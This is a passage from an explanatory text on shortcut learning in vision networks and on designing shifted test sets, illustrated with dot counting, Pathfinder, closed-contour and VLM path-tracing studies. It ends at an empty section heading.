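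Simplicity can't be the whole explanation for shortcuts. In the four-point task, the background is as simple as the shape and less accurate, yet gradient descent still gives the background weight.

These results depend on two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it alone gives the correct label, and its availability is how easily a particular network can extract and use it in training. The noisy feature in the synthetic dataset was less predictive than the competing features but more available. Shah and colleagues also describe experiments by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen on colour, shape and texture. In these experiments, training strengthened networks' reliance on useful features that could already be partly read from an untrained network. So features can differ in availability before training begins.

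### A shortcut of one pixel

An available feature can be tiny. In *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues wanted to make published photographs useless for unauthorised training. For each CIFAR-10 class, their program searched 8,192 combinations of pixel position and colour for the one that stood out most consistently from the original images. It then set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. They trained networks on the altered images and tested them on unaltered ones, where guessing would give 10% accuracy.

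| Network | Test accuracy after training on original images | After training on one-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.1% | 11.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.1% | 12.8% |
| CCT-7-3×1 (a small vision transformer) | 89.0% | 18.0% |

Larger networks did no better. Six versions of WideResNet, ranging from 0.37 million to 146 million parameters, scored between 15% and 22% with no clear trend.

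The altered images kept their ordinary content: a ResNet-18 trained on the originals classified 99.5% of the altered training images correctly, so a rule based on the objects still fitted the data almost perfectly. Yet even a network first trained on the originals lost its accuracy after further training on the altered images. Wu and colleagues also found that when training accuracy first reached 90%, the parameters had moved much less from their starting values on the altered images than on the originals. They argue that gradient descent tends to find solutions near its starting point, so it reached the pixel rule before the more distant rule based on objects.

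Disrupting the pixel during training improved test accuracy. RandAugment, which applies random transformations to the training images, raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 15.6% to 71.2%. Adding Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, raised it to 79.7%. The experiment is an extreme case because the researchers chose pixels that stand out and made them match the class without exception.

### What people learn from the same images

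In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) compared how people and a ResNet-50 learn from clearly visible features. In each experiment, they asked 25 people to learn five categories of figures made from coloured patches. Each category had its own overall shape and a second cue, such as the colour of one segment. They then tested participants on images with only one of the cues to see which one each person had learned.

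When shape and a second cue were both perfectly predictive, people learned the shape. On images where the only cue was the location of a patch, the colour of a segment or the size of the patches, they scored between 20% and 24%, where guessing gives 20%. The researchers then removed the shape from a fifth of the training images, so that only the second cue was always present. People still scored at chance on that cue. The ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, relied more on the second cue in the first version of the experiment and used it almost exclusively in the second. It still relied more on this more predictive cue even when the researchers had first trained it on images designed to encourage the use of shape and then frozen 49 of its 50 layers.

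The network learned all four of the other cues, but people failed to learn two of them even when there was no shape to choose instead. They scored 98.7% when the cue was the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% when it was patch size, but stayed at chance for segment colour and patch location. Telling them what to look for and giving them three seconds per image instead of one did not help. The researchers suggest that these cues demand too much of working memory.

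Judged by the training labels, the network learned the better rule, because it found the cue that predicted the labels perfectly and people missed it. People's inductive bias protects them from some shortcuts but does not make them better at finding whatever predicts the label. People also do not always rely on shape. When the colour of the whole figure was the second cue, 13 of the 25 participants used colour, and 18 of 25 did so once shape had become less reliable. The participants had also spent their lives seeing objects with stable shapes, and Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for every difference between people and networks.

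### Treating easy success as a warning

If shortcuts are usually easy to learn, ease of learning can help to find them. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), Dagaev, Roads and colleagues assume that a very simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut. They therefore train a small network that can learn only simple rules. If it does nearly as well as a large one, the dataset may contain a shortcut.

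Researchers compared a small and a large network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On ordinary images, the small network scored 8.5% and the large one 41.4%. After the researchers gave every class its own artificial texture, the scores rose to 70.1% and 88.0%. But when the networks were trained on the textured images and tested on ordinary ones, both scored below 1%. A small gap between a simple model and a large one can be a warning of a shortcut, but it does not by itself prove there is one, because the gap can also be small on easy tasks. On ordinary MNIST digits, a simple linear model scored 90.8% and a large network 99.6%.

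The small network can also guide the training of the large one. Each training image gets a weight of 1 minus the probability that the small network assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 99%, the image gets a weight of 0.01 and has little influence on the large network. If it is 60%, the weight is 0.4.

Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added a shortcut, either a short coloured line or a faint noise pattern, to 30% of the training images. After ordinary training, a ResNet-56 did very well on test images with their class's usual shortcut and poorly on images with the other class's shortcut. After weighted training, its accuracy was similarly high on both kinds of image and on images without a shortcut, but slightly lower than after ordinary training on images where the shortcut would have helped.

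The first network had to be small. Using only the weights it gave the images, a simple classifier could identify which ones contained the coloured line with 91.5% accuracy. With weights from a large network, accuracy was 70.0%, no better than calling every image ordinary. But there is no sure way to choose the right size. A small network that can learn part of the intended rule will also reduce the weight of useful images. The benefit was smaller for pairs that were easy to tell apart.

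The method also needs training images that the shortcut does not explain, and in these experiments 70% of them had no shortcut. If every image had contained one, as in the one-pixel data, the small network could have learned to classify them all. Giving every image the same low weight would then have had no effect, because the method rescales the weights within each batch.

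## How a shifted test set is designed

In the stars-and-moons experiment, random positions exposed the location rule because they broke the link between position and label but left the shapes alone. A designer can apply the same idea to other tasks in six steps:

1. State the intended rule, so that every test image has a correct answer.
2. List rival rules that would also fit the training data.
3. Change a feature on which the rivals depend, while keeping the correct answer fixed.
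4. Make a second change, as a control, that should harm neither the intended rule nor the rivals.
5. Measure people on the same images.
6. Grade the difficulty, to find out where accuracy starts to fall.

Geirhos and colleagues require a test set to have a clear shift in the distribution and a well-defined intended solution. If the shift is hard to see, they suggest training a classifier to tell the old images from the new ones. For a network trained on photographs, white noise is certainly out of distribution, but it has no intended solution because no answer would be correct. They also want most current models to struggle with the test, since researchers have limited time. However, a collection of tests chosen for their difficulty will make networks look worse than a representative collection would.

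The second step depends on the designer's imagination, but deliberately limited models can help. If a model can answer questions about a film without being given the film, the questions must contain a shortcut. For photographs, researchers have used restricted networks such as BagNet, which classifies images from small patches, to test how well local cues predict the label.

### Counting dots

Suppose a network must detect whether an image contains more than ten dots. The training images contain between 5 and 16 black dots, with each number equally common, and every dot covers 100 pixels. Ten dots cover 1,000 pixels and eleven cover 1,100, so a rule that outputs "more than ten" whenever an image has over 1,050 black pixels is right on every training and held-out image without counting the dots.

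To separate this ink rule from counting, the designer makes three sets of 400 images. Half of the images in each set have more than ten dots.

- **Constant ink:** every image has 1,050 black pixels, so the dots get smaller as their number grows. The ink rule gives the same answer every time.
- **Reversed ink:** an image with n dots has as much ink as 21 − n ordinary dots. Sixteen dots share 500 pixels, while five dots share 1,600.
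- **Square dots:** squares of 100 pixels replace the round dots. The amount of ink is the same as in training, so this set is the control.

| Rule | Constant ink | Reversed ink | Square dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Counting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any rule that novelty disrupts | reduced | reduced | reduced |

A score of 50% on the constant-ink set could mean that the network relies on ink, or that it fails on anything unfamiliar. A score near 100% on the square dots makes the second explanation much less likely. The reversed set also helps separate the two explanations, because a network that is guessing would score about 50% there, while one that relies on ink would score close to zero.

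The typical sampling error in a measured accuracy, called the standard error, is √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the true accuracy and n is the number of images. At 50% accuracy and 400 images, it is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points, so about 95% of such test sets would give a score between 45% and 55%. That is precise enough to separate 0%, 50% and 100%, but not 50% from 53%. The standard error covers only the choice of images, and networks trained with different seeds can differ far more on shifted images than on held-out ones, so the designer should also test several training runs.

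The designer can vary the difficulty by giving an image with n dots as much ink as n + k(21 − 2n) ordinary dots. Setting k to 0 gives the training images, ½ gives every image the same amount of ink, and 1 reverses the ink, so that images with fewer dots have more of it. The ink rule scores 100% for every k below ½ and 0% for every k above it. If a network were instead disturbed by unusual dot sizes, its accuracy would more probably fall gradually as k moved away from 0. ImageNet-C also grades its distortions, using five levels of severity. The accuracies that D'Amour and colleagues reported for it come from the most severe level, so they don't show how the networks would do with mild distortions.

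A human baseline for this task would depend on viewing time, because people with unlimited time can count the dots. In one experiment in *Visual perception can account for the close relation between numerosity processing*, participants saw two sets of 5 to 32 dots for 200 milliseconds and had to estimate which had more. *Congruency effects in dot comparison tasks* reports that dot area affected younger participants' judgements at a moderate display time, and adults' judgements too when the display was shorter. A network misled by dot size may therefore be making the same mistake as a hurried person, which a baseline from people with unlimited time would not show.

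Malhotra and colleagues used a similar design to compare people with a ResNet-50. They tested images with only one cue, images that paired shape and the second cue as in training, and images in which the two conflicted. On conflict images, they counted the category indicated by shape as correct. Each way of solving the task would produce a different pattern of accuracy across these images.

| What the learner uses | Both cues | Cues in conflict | Shape alone | Second cue alone |
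|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second cue | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

They also calculated what an ideal statistical learner with no prior preference would do. In most of the experiments, it followed shape on about half the conflict images. But when the second cue was the location of a coloured patch, it mostly followed location, because the empty background at the other possible places added to the information from the patch itself. Without this calculation, the two cues would have looked evenly balanced in that experiment.

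### Kinds of shift

Designers can change many things besides a single cue, and different changes expose different rivals.

| Shift | Example | A rival it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Decorrelated or reversed cue | Cows on sand and camels on grass | Classifying by background |
| Held-out combination | A new object, learned upright and then shown rotated, after training on other rotated objects | Storing each view of each object separately |
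| Longer or larger problem | Longer lines to trace than in training | Following a line for only a fixed distance |
| Changed surface appearance | Sketches instead of photographs | Classifying by texture |
| New recording conditions | Photographs from a new type of camera | Using traces left by the old cameras |

Decorrelated and reversed cues allow the sharpest predictions, as in the dot example, but the designer has to know the cue beforehand. A held-out combination contains only familiar elements, so a network can't fail on it because an element is new. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments of this kind with seven well-known networks. No architecture was enough by itself for a network to recognise an object in a new position or orientation after training on a single view. After training on other objects that had undergone the same kind of change,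 the networks could do so even for unfamiliar classes.

Longer or larger problems are useful when the intended rule works at any size but rival rules don't. They don't rule out every rival, though. An image with 30 ordinary dots also has a lot of ink, so a network that judges number by the amount of ink would still answer correctly. Adding dots to the same frame also crowds them, which could cause errors even if the network's rule has no size limit.

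Changes in surface appearance are often easy to produce in bulk, since a program can distort thousands of existing images without changing their labels. Images recorded under new conditions are closer to those a network meets in use, but they tend to differ in several ways at once and can be scarce. The retinal stress test of D'Amour and colleagues had 287 photographs from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the standard test set. ObjectNet controls background, rotation and viewpoint, which makes their effects easier to separate.

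### Three kinds of stress test

Stress tests can also differ in how researchers compare the answers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* starts with a "contract", an explicit statement of how a model should behave that a test could prove false. For example, "accuracy is the same for every skin type" and "changing the size of the dots never changes the answer" are both contracts. The paper describes three ways to test contracts.

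A stratified evaluation divides an existing test set by some feature and compares accuracy across the parts, as D'Amour and colleagues did with skin types. It can't cover combinations of features that are missing from the data, and some parts may be small. The rarest skin type they analysed had only 109 images.

In a shifted evaluation, researchers draw test images from a new distribution and measure average accuracy on it. They get this distribution either by transforming old images, as in ImageNet-C, or by collecting new ones in a different way, as in ObjectNet.

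Contrastive evaluations compare a network's answers on matched versions of the same image. For the dots, a designer could redraw each image with smaller dots in the same places and count how often the answer changes. This can reveal faults that average accuracy hides. Suppose a network scores 80% on both the original and the redrawn images. It may have given the same answers throughout, or it may have changed its answer on as many as 40% of the images, with 20% going from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right. Only comparing the answers image by image can distinguish these cases. The designer must also know how the change should affect the correct answer.

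### Stimuli from cognitive psychology

Psychologists have long made images that isolate a single visual ability, and they know how people respond to many of them. Biscione and colleagues argue that researchers comparing networks with human vision have made too little use of this work. Most comparisons measure how well a network predicts human behaviour or brain activity across a collection of ordinary images. But shape, texture and background are usually correlated in such images, so a network that uses texture may predict the responses of a brain that uses shape. Biscione and colleagues cite an analysis of Brain-Score, a well-known benchmark of this kind, in which the predictions for two visual areas of the brain depended largely on scene backgrounds.

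The toolbox MindSet: Vision contains image sets for 30 psychological findings. One is amodal completion, in which people see a whole square behind a disc that covers its corner. The control image shows the disc separately from a square with a disc-shaped notch. The same parts of the square are visible in both images, so the amount of visible square can't explain a difference in a network's response. Designers often match other simple properties for the same reason, including brightness, contrast and edge length.

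The toolbox supports three testing methods:

- **Classification.** A trained network labels altered images of familiar classes, such as dotted outlines.
- **Similarity.** Researchers compare the activity that two images produce inside the network. This works even for shapes that belong to none of the network's classes. If the network completes hidden shapes, the covered square should produce activity more like that for a whole square than the notched square does.
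- **Decoding.** Researchers freeze the network and train a small additional network, called a decoder, to read a quantity such as line length from its internal activity. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer when the fins at its ends point outward than when they point inward. The decoder learns from images with the fins scattered around the line, and the researchers then test it on images with the fins attached.

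Biscione and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers, on nine of the experiments. For the similarity and decoding tests, they mainly report results from the layer of each network that showed the largest effect. By this measure, the networks showed amodal completion. Like people, they also responded more to a curved edge becoming straight than to a change in its degree of curvature. But they lacked people's sensitivity to relations between parts, such as whether one part is above or below another. The results on illusions were mixed.

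The layer-by-layer results in the paper's appendix are much weaker. The differences for amodal completion were tiny and inconsistent between layers, and the authors say that selecting the layer with the largest effect is uninformative. Most decoders failed to generalise from the scattered images to the illusions, and some even predicted negative sizes, so these tests don't establish whether the networks are subject to the illusions. One large transformer showed the expected Müller-Lyer pattern in its middle layers, although the main text reports a consistent failure.

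Pairs of touching shapes gave a more promising similarity result. Many networks treated a pair separated at the point of contact as more like the original than a pair separated by a cut through one of the shapes. People also see the first kind of separation as more natural. In one very large convolutional network, the average difference in similarity was 0.212 for unfamiliar shapes and 0.125 for familiar ones such as circles and triangles. People's judgements should follow the same pattern for both, so a single set of shapes would have been a poor basis for a general claim.

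The classification results are easier to interpret because they don't depend on choosing a layer or training a decoder. People recognise over 90% of the line drawings, dotted drawings, silhouettes and textured shapes. The networks did much worse on all of them, even when the researchers looked for the correct answer among a network's five highest-scoring labels. The networks did best on plain line drawings and silhouettes.

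These 15 networks were not VLMs. Biscione and colleagues report that when GPT-4 first came out, it recognised silhouettes and line drawings well but mistook a textured banana for a crescent moon or a pair of scissors. Other researchers later ran 22 of the 30 experiments on VLMs from 2024, including GPT-4o. The newer models did much better on silhouettes, dotted drawings and textured shapes, but did worse than people on many tests of simpler visual abilities. Biscione and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4o's improvement on textured shapes reflects more human-like vision or training on similar images.

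### Ambiguous labels

Altering an image can remove the information needed to answer correctly. Biscione and colleagues found that a drawn object filled with a texture was still easy to recognise, but that texturing the background as well could make recognition difficult, depending on the characters used. In the dot task, large dots might touch and look like a single dot. Testing people on the altered images can reveal such problems before researchers count the resulting mistakes as a network's errors.

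Sometimes it is unclear whether a correct answer is desirable, so the designer has to decide what the test is meant to measure before seeing the scores. For example, another MindSet image set includes silhouettes whose top halves have been mirrored, which keeps local details but makes the overall shape wrong. People recognise far fewer of these than normal silhouettes, while networks in earlier work did about as well on both. The networks' high accuracy is a good result if the test is meant to measure accuracy, but it counts against them if the test is meant to measure human-like use of overall shape.

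### New confounds

Changing one feature usually changes others. In the constant-ink set, the total length of the dots' outlines still grows with their number. If an ordinary dot has one unit of outline, n dots sharing 1,050 pixels have √(10.5n) units, which exceeds 10.5 exactly when there are more than ten dots. A network that summed the edges and used 10.5 as its threshold would score 100% on this set without counting. The reversed set reveals this rule because the total outline there is √(n(21 − n)), which is the same for five dots as for sixteen, so the network would score 50%. The control also lowers the network's score, to 92%, because squares have about 13% more outline than discs of the same area, which makes it misjudge images with ten squares.

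Researchers who study number sense in people face the same problem. Leibovich and Henik (2013), in *Magnitude processing in non-symbolic stimuli*, note that total area and density both correlate highly with number, and that different ways of handling this sometimes lead to contradictory results. Some of these cues can't be controlled together. Two sets of dots that differ in number but cover the same overall space must differ in density. *Ratio dependence in small number discrimination is affected by the experimental procedure* therefore equalised space in half of its controlled trials and density in the other half. *Using Hierarchical Linear Models to Examine Approximate Number System Acuity* reports the objection that participants can still use whichever cues a given trial leaves uncontrolled. One such cue is the convex hull, the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the dots.

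*From automatic integration to selective control* uses a more recent design that varies convex hull and dot size independently and keeps total area, spacing and brightness within narrow ranges. Another solution is to make several versions of the images, each with a different weakness. MindSet includes shaded, unshaded and silhouette versions of three-dimensional shapes, because a network might otherwise respond to differences in shading rather than form.

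### Tuning on the shifted set

A shifted set also loses its value if developers train on it or repeatedly choose models by their scores on it. Suppose they respond to the ink rule's failure by adding constant-ink and reversed-ink images to the training data. In both kinds of image, dots are smaller than 100 pixels when there are more than ten, and larger when there are ten or fewer. A network could now use ink when the dots have their ordinary size and dot size when they don't. It would score 100% on the original images and on all three shifted sets, still without counting. It would score only 50% on a fresh set in which every dot covers 150 pixels, because it would always answer "ten or fewer".

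Geirhos and colleagues expect shifted tests to need revision as models improve. They cite the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning in language. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers found that it allowed more shortcuts than its designers had foreseen. Biscione and colleagues agree that a fixed set of human scores for each of their experiments would be useful, but worry that it would encourage researchers to compete on that dataset instead of designing further experiments. They supply programs that generate new images with different settings. New images of the same kind guard against memorisation but keep any confound built into the design, so developers also need kinds of shift that they have not used for tuning. Such shifts are harder to find for models trained on web data, which may already include similar images, so the LAION-C test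 set uses unusual distortions.

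## Contour tracing

Contour tracing is the task of following a line through an image, for example to find which device a cable in a tangle leads to. The answer can't be found from any small part of the image. Two dots at opposite ends of a picture full of curves are on the same curve only if it is unbroken between them, so a gap anywhere along the way changes the answer, even when the areas around both dots are unchanged. A network that recognises edges and corners well still has to combine them along a route that differs from image to image.

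Tracing a contour is hard for convolutional networks because each unit responds to only one part of the image, its receptive field. If every layer applies 3-by-3 filters at full resolution, each layer extends the receptive field by one pixel in every direction, so a unit in the tenth layer has a receptive field of only 21 by 21 pixels. Practical networks shrink the image between layers, which makes receptive fields grow much faster but can lose fine detail about where each line runs.

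People seem to trace lines in steps, according to psychological research summarised in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Local features are enough to group simple structures, but where nearby lines make it unclear which way a line continues, people extend the group bit by bit along the line they have chosen. Psychologists call this incremental grouping. Experiments since the 1980s suggest that it requires attention to one stretch after another, and that it gets harder as curves become longer, more cluttered or more ambiguous. According to *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (Linsley, Ashok and colleagues, 2020), people take longer to respond to longer contours but are no less accurate. A network that traced this way would need more steps for longer lines, but it would stay accurate if it could take them.

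### Pathfinder

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, turned curve tracing into a large test for networks, called Pathfinder. Each 150-by-150-pixel image shows two white circles and two long, curving paths of white dashes among many shorter paths, all on a black background. The network has to decide whether the circles lie on the same path. The circles sit either at the two ends of one long path or at one end of each long path.

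The program that draws the images prevents several shortcuts. It starts the two long paths near each other, because otherwise the circles would tend to be farther apart when the answer is no. It then adds dashes to the two paths alternately, choosing each new direction at random but favouring gentle turns. It then adds distractor paths, each a third as long as the main ones, until the image contains 150 dashes. Every image has two long-path ends with a circle and two without, so looking for a loose end or a lone circle does not reveal the answer.

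The three versions of the test have main paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. Each extra dash multiplies the number of shapes a path can take, so longer paths are harder to learn as fixed patterns. The 6-dash version has room for 69 distractors of two dashes each, and the 9-dash version has room for 44 distractors of three dashes each. Because the distractors are longer, a network has to follow a line further before it can tell a distractor from a main path.

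The researchers compared feedforward networks, which process an image in a single pass through their layers, with a recurrent network of their own, the horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU). If x is an early layer's response to the image and h(t) is the network's state after t steps, the next state is

h(t + 1) = F(x, h(t)).

The function F is the same at every step. In the hGRU, each unit can suppress and then strengthen the activity of units up to seven pixels away, and learned gates control how much of the old state remains. Activity can therefore spread along a path over several steps without more layers. The design imitates connections in the visual cortex between cells that respond to different parts of the visual field.

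An hGRU with one recurrent layer and eight steps came close to perfect accuracy on all three versions. It needed four steps for 6-dash paths, six for 9-dash paths and eight for 14-dash paths, much as people need more time for longer curves. Feedforward networks of similar design did far worse, despite having up to ten times as many parameters. One-layer networks performed at chance on the two longer versions. Most three-layer networks learned the 9-dash version but made little progress on the 14-dash one. Among the five-layer networks, only the one with the largest filters came close to the hGRU's accuracy on the 14-dash version.

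Recurrence greatly reduced the number of parameters needed to learn contour tracing, but some much larger feedforward networks also learned it. A ResNet with 152 layers learned all three versions of the task, using nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the hGRU, while ResNets with 18 and 50 layers did not. Three networks designed to label every pixel of an image also learned the task, with at least 200 times as many parameters as the hGRU.

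In the 2018 experiment, the researchers trained and tested each network on paths of the same length. This was not a shifted test, so the results show how difficult tracing is to learn within one distribution. The networks that failed had low held-out accuracy, so nobody would have thought they could trace. The results don't show whether the successful networks had learned a rule that works on other kinds of path.

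### Longer paths than in training

In 2020, Linsley and colleagues trained networks only on 14-dash paths and then tested them on paths of 14, 20 and 25 dashes. They also changed the task so that the network had to mark every pixel of the path that starts at a white dot. They scored the answers by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the network's answer and the true path divided by the number in at least one of them. A perfect answer scores 1.

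The standard hGRU had a weakness that the held-out score did not reveal. It marked the path well after six steps, the number used in training, but its answer fell apart when the researchers let it run for 40. Longer paths need more steps, so this matters for generalisation. The researchers therefore added a penalty during training to encourage the network's state to settle. The idea comes from functions called contractions, for which there is a number λ below 1 such that, for any two states h₁ and h₂,

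‖F(x, h₁) − F(x, h₂)‖ ≤ λ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

Each step then shrinks the difference between two states to at most λ times its previous size, so the network approaches a single final state and stays there. The researchers set λ to 0.9. In a true contraction with this value, 40 steps would reduce any difference to at most about 1.5% of its original size. The penalty only encourages this behaviour near the network's final state and does not guarantee it.

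The hGRUs with and without the penalty both scored 0.98 on held-out 14-dash images, but the one with the penalty did far better on the longer paths, another case of underspecification. An hGRU trained with both the penalty and a memory-saving method scored only 0.95 on held-out images but also generalised far better than the standard hGRU.

So recurrence alone did not produce a rule that carried over well to longer paths. Training also had to make the repeated operation stable. The longer versions of Pathfinder also have longer distractors, so the test changed the clutter as well as the path. But the longer images were not too hard to learn, since 80-step networks trained separately on each length scored above 0.90 on all three.

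### Closed and open contours

Deciding whether a line is closed also seems to require following it all the way round. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, using images of black lines on a grey background. Each image was 256 by 256 pixels and had a main contour of three to nine straight segments, either closed or with a gap. The main contour was surrounded by 10 to 25 "flankers", open lines of one or two segments. The images were generated in pairs that had the same flankers and differed only in whether the main contour was closed.

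The researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 14,000 of these images. It scored 99.95% on held-out images, or about three errors in 5,600.

Nineteen people did a version of the task. They saw one image with a closed contour and one with an open contour, each for a tenth of a second, and reported which had the closed one. They were right 88.39% of the time. The network's higher score doesn't show that it is better at the task, because people saw each image only briefly and compared two images, while the network judged one at a time.

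The researchers then tested the network on 15 variants of the images without further training.

| ResNet-50's accuracy | Variants |
|---|---|
| High | No flankers; flankers with one long and one short segment; more segments in the main contour; curved contours 50 or 100 pixels across; curved contours with an extra dashed, closed flanker; curved contours with curved, open flankers |
| Reduced | Curved contours 150 pixels across; lines without grey pixels at their edges |
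| At or near chance | Three changes of line width; white lines; white lines with black borders; dashed curved contours |

The network handled curved contours after training only on straight segments, but it failed when the lines were white or had a different width. This is odd for a network that is supposed to detect closed contours, because neither the color nor the width of a line affects whether a contour is closed.

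A badly placed decision threshold cannot explain the failures. The network outputs one number per image and classifies the contour as open or closed by whether that number is above or below a threshold. Changing the line colour might shift all the numbers upward but still leave open and closed contours separable, and a fixed threshold would then give misleadingly low accuracy. Funke and colleagues therefore chose the best threshold separately for each variant. Even with this advantage, which a user with unlabelled images would not have, the network's accuracy on white lines was close to chance.

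People scored 90.52% on white lines, about the same as on black ones. The study reports human accuracy for no other variant, but the researchers expected people to do well on the rest too. That is plausible for a change of line width. It is less clear for dashed contours, because even a closed one has gaps. Each of those gaps covers only 9 degrees of the contour, though, compared with 60 degrees for the gap in an open contour, so people could probably still tell closed contours from open ones.

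### The end-point cue

The researchers tested whether the task required tracing by training BagNet-33 on it. This modified ResNet-50 scores each 33-by-33-pixel patch of an image separately and then combines the scores, so it cannot follow a line from one patch to the next. It still reached close to 90% accuracy.

Because BagNet scores every patch separately, the researchers could map which parts of an image counted as evidence for an open contour. The strongest evidence was often the free end of a short segment. Flanker segments were all at least 32 pixels long, while segments of the main contour could be much shorter, so a short segment with a free end usually belonged to an open main contour. If no patch showed such an end, the contour was probably closed. This cue would miss an open contour whose end segments were both long, which may be one reason BagNet did not reach 100% accuracy.

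The designers matched the two classes carefully but still left a local cue in the data. The cue came from a setting for the flankers, which were meant only to make the task harder.

In one variant, each two-part flanker had one long and one short segment, which put short segments with free ends in both open and closed images. BagNet failed on these images, as expected, but the ResNet-50 still did well, so it can't have depended heavily on the end-point cue.

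The rule that the ResNet-50 used remains unknown. It worked for curved contours, more segments and different flankers, so it was more general than BagNet's, but it depended on the width and colour of the lines. The network may have combined information around the whole contour, but from line detectors that had adapted to thin black lines. In that case, its failures would be better evidence about how it detects lines than about whether it follows them. Training it a little further on single white lines, without any closed contours, and then testing it on white lines could help to show whether this explanation is right.

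### Contour detection without recurrence

Results on Pathfinder suggested that recurrence helps with tracing, and in many theories of human vision it is necessary for linking separate edges into a contour. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) report evidence against this view from AlexNet, an early feedforward convolutional network with no connections between units in the same layer.

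Each image contained 256 small striped patches on a 16-by-16 grid. In half the images, 12 of the patches lined up along a path. In the others, those 12 patches kept their positions but pointed in random directions, so position and density could not reveal the contour. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to detect whether a contour was present.

| AlexNet's training | Best accuracy in any layer |
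|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | below 60% |
| ImageNet | 68% |
| ImageNet, then contour detection | 94.3% |

A network might detect a contour from neighbouring patches with similar directions, whether or not they line up. To test for this shortcut, Doshi and colleagues moved the contour's patches sideways, off the path, without changing their directions. Accuracy fell steadily and was near chance when the patches had moved by up to 8 pixels, half their width. Neighbouring patches still had similar directions at that point, so the network must have been using their alignment.

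To find out what made this possible, the researchers built versions of AlexNet with small receptive fields, called PinholeNets. They compared these networks' accuracy after contour training, using a classifier on the fifth convolutional layer.

| Network | Receptive field in the fifth layer (pixels) | Contour detection |
|---|---|---|
| PinholeNet P11 | 11 × 11 | 52.3% |
| PinholeNet P17 | 17 × 17 | 57.0% |
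| PinholeNet P31 | 31 × 31 | 61.8% |
| PinholeNet P33 | 33 × 33 | 70.7% |
| AlexNet | 195 × 195 | 88.8% |

The PinholeNets recognised ImageNet objects nearly as well as AlexNet, with the weakest about 10 percentage points behind. An AlexNet whose ImageNet training stopped halfway recognised objects no better than the PinholeNets but reached 89.3% on contours. AlexNet's wider receptive fields therefore explain its advantage on contours better than general skill does. BagNet, which is limited to 33-pixel patches, came close to 90% on closed contours because the images contained a local cue. A network with the same limit reached only about 71% on these more tightly controlled images.

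The network was highly accurate but did not detect contours as people do. Seventy-eight participants looked for the contour in 1,000 pairs of images, and they did worse as the contour became more sharply curved. The network trained on a wide range of curvatures did not show this decline, and its results for individual pairs correlated only weakly with people's (r = 0.19). The researchers then trained 16 networks, each on contours with a single curvature. The network trained on contours that turned by 20 degrees at each patch matched people best. Its correlation with them was 0.77, close to the limit of about 0.79 set by the inconsistency of the human answers, and it also became less accurate on sharper curves.

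The researchers did not train any network on human answers, but they used those answers to identify the best of the 16. The study therefore shows that a feedforward network can behave like people on this task, but not that human vision works this way. The researchers suggest that recurrent processes may clean up the input before a feedforward hierarchy combines it.

The task is also easier than tracing in that the network only had to detect a contour, not establish whether two marked points lie on the same one. All the contours had 12 patches, so the task did not test paths longer than those in training. A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers and cannot take extra steps for longer paths, so recurrence may still be an advantage there, as the 2020 results suggest.

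### Following wires with vision-language models

Vision-language models (VLMs) can attempt these tasks without special training, because a user can ask where a line leads. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) drew circuit diagrams with a central board and 4 to 10 components, and asked the model to name the component at the other end of a given wire. They made three versions to control for colour. In the first, every wire has its own colour, so a model can find the answer by matching the colours at the two ends. In the second, the wires share five colours, so colour still narrows the choice. In the third, all wires are the same colour, so the model has to follow the wire.

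Berman and Deng tested three visual abilities in models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and o4-mini. The models had the most trouble following a continuous line, and they tried to compensate by using other cues in the image. The single human evaluator scored 99.5% on this task, against roughly 14% for guessing.

Newer models did much better on a related test a year later, though not all of them did. In *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026), each image shows one path of straight segments with a coloured marker at every corner. The model is given the first marker and has to list the rest in order. The table shows how often models got the whole list right and how many markers they put in the correct position.

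| Model | Whole list correct | Markers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 82.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, automatic reasoning | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2% | 41.9% |

If errors were independent, 94.9% accuracy per marker would give a completely correct list for only about 62% of nine-marker paths (0.949⁹). The best model scored 82.3% overall, so its errors were probably concentrated in a smaller number of images. A model that follows the path correctly up to some point and then loses it would tend to produce this pattern.

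Petrova and colleagues varied how often the path crossed itself, how much it wound, how many corners it had and whether other lines ran nearby. Crossings lowered accuracy most. Accuracy was fairly stable just before the first crossing and dropped sharply at the crossing itself, where more than one continuation looks plausible. Nearby lines lowered it less, but their effect built up as the path passed more of them.

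The models also did better on paths that ran left to right than on those that ran right to left. The correct answer doesn't depend on direction, so biases learned from text or page layouts may influence how the models trace paths.

### Spirals with closely spaced turns

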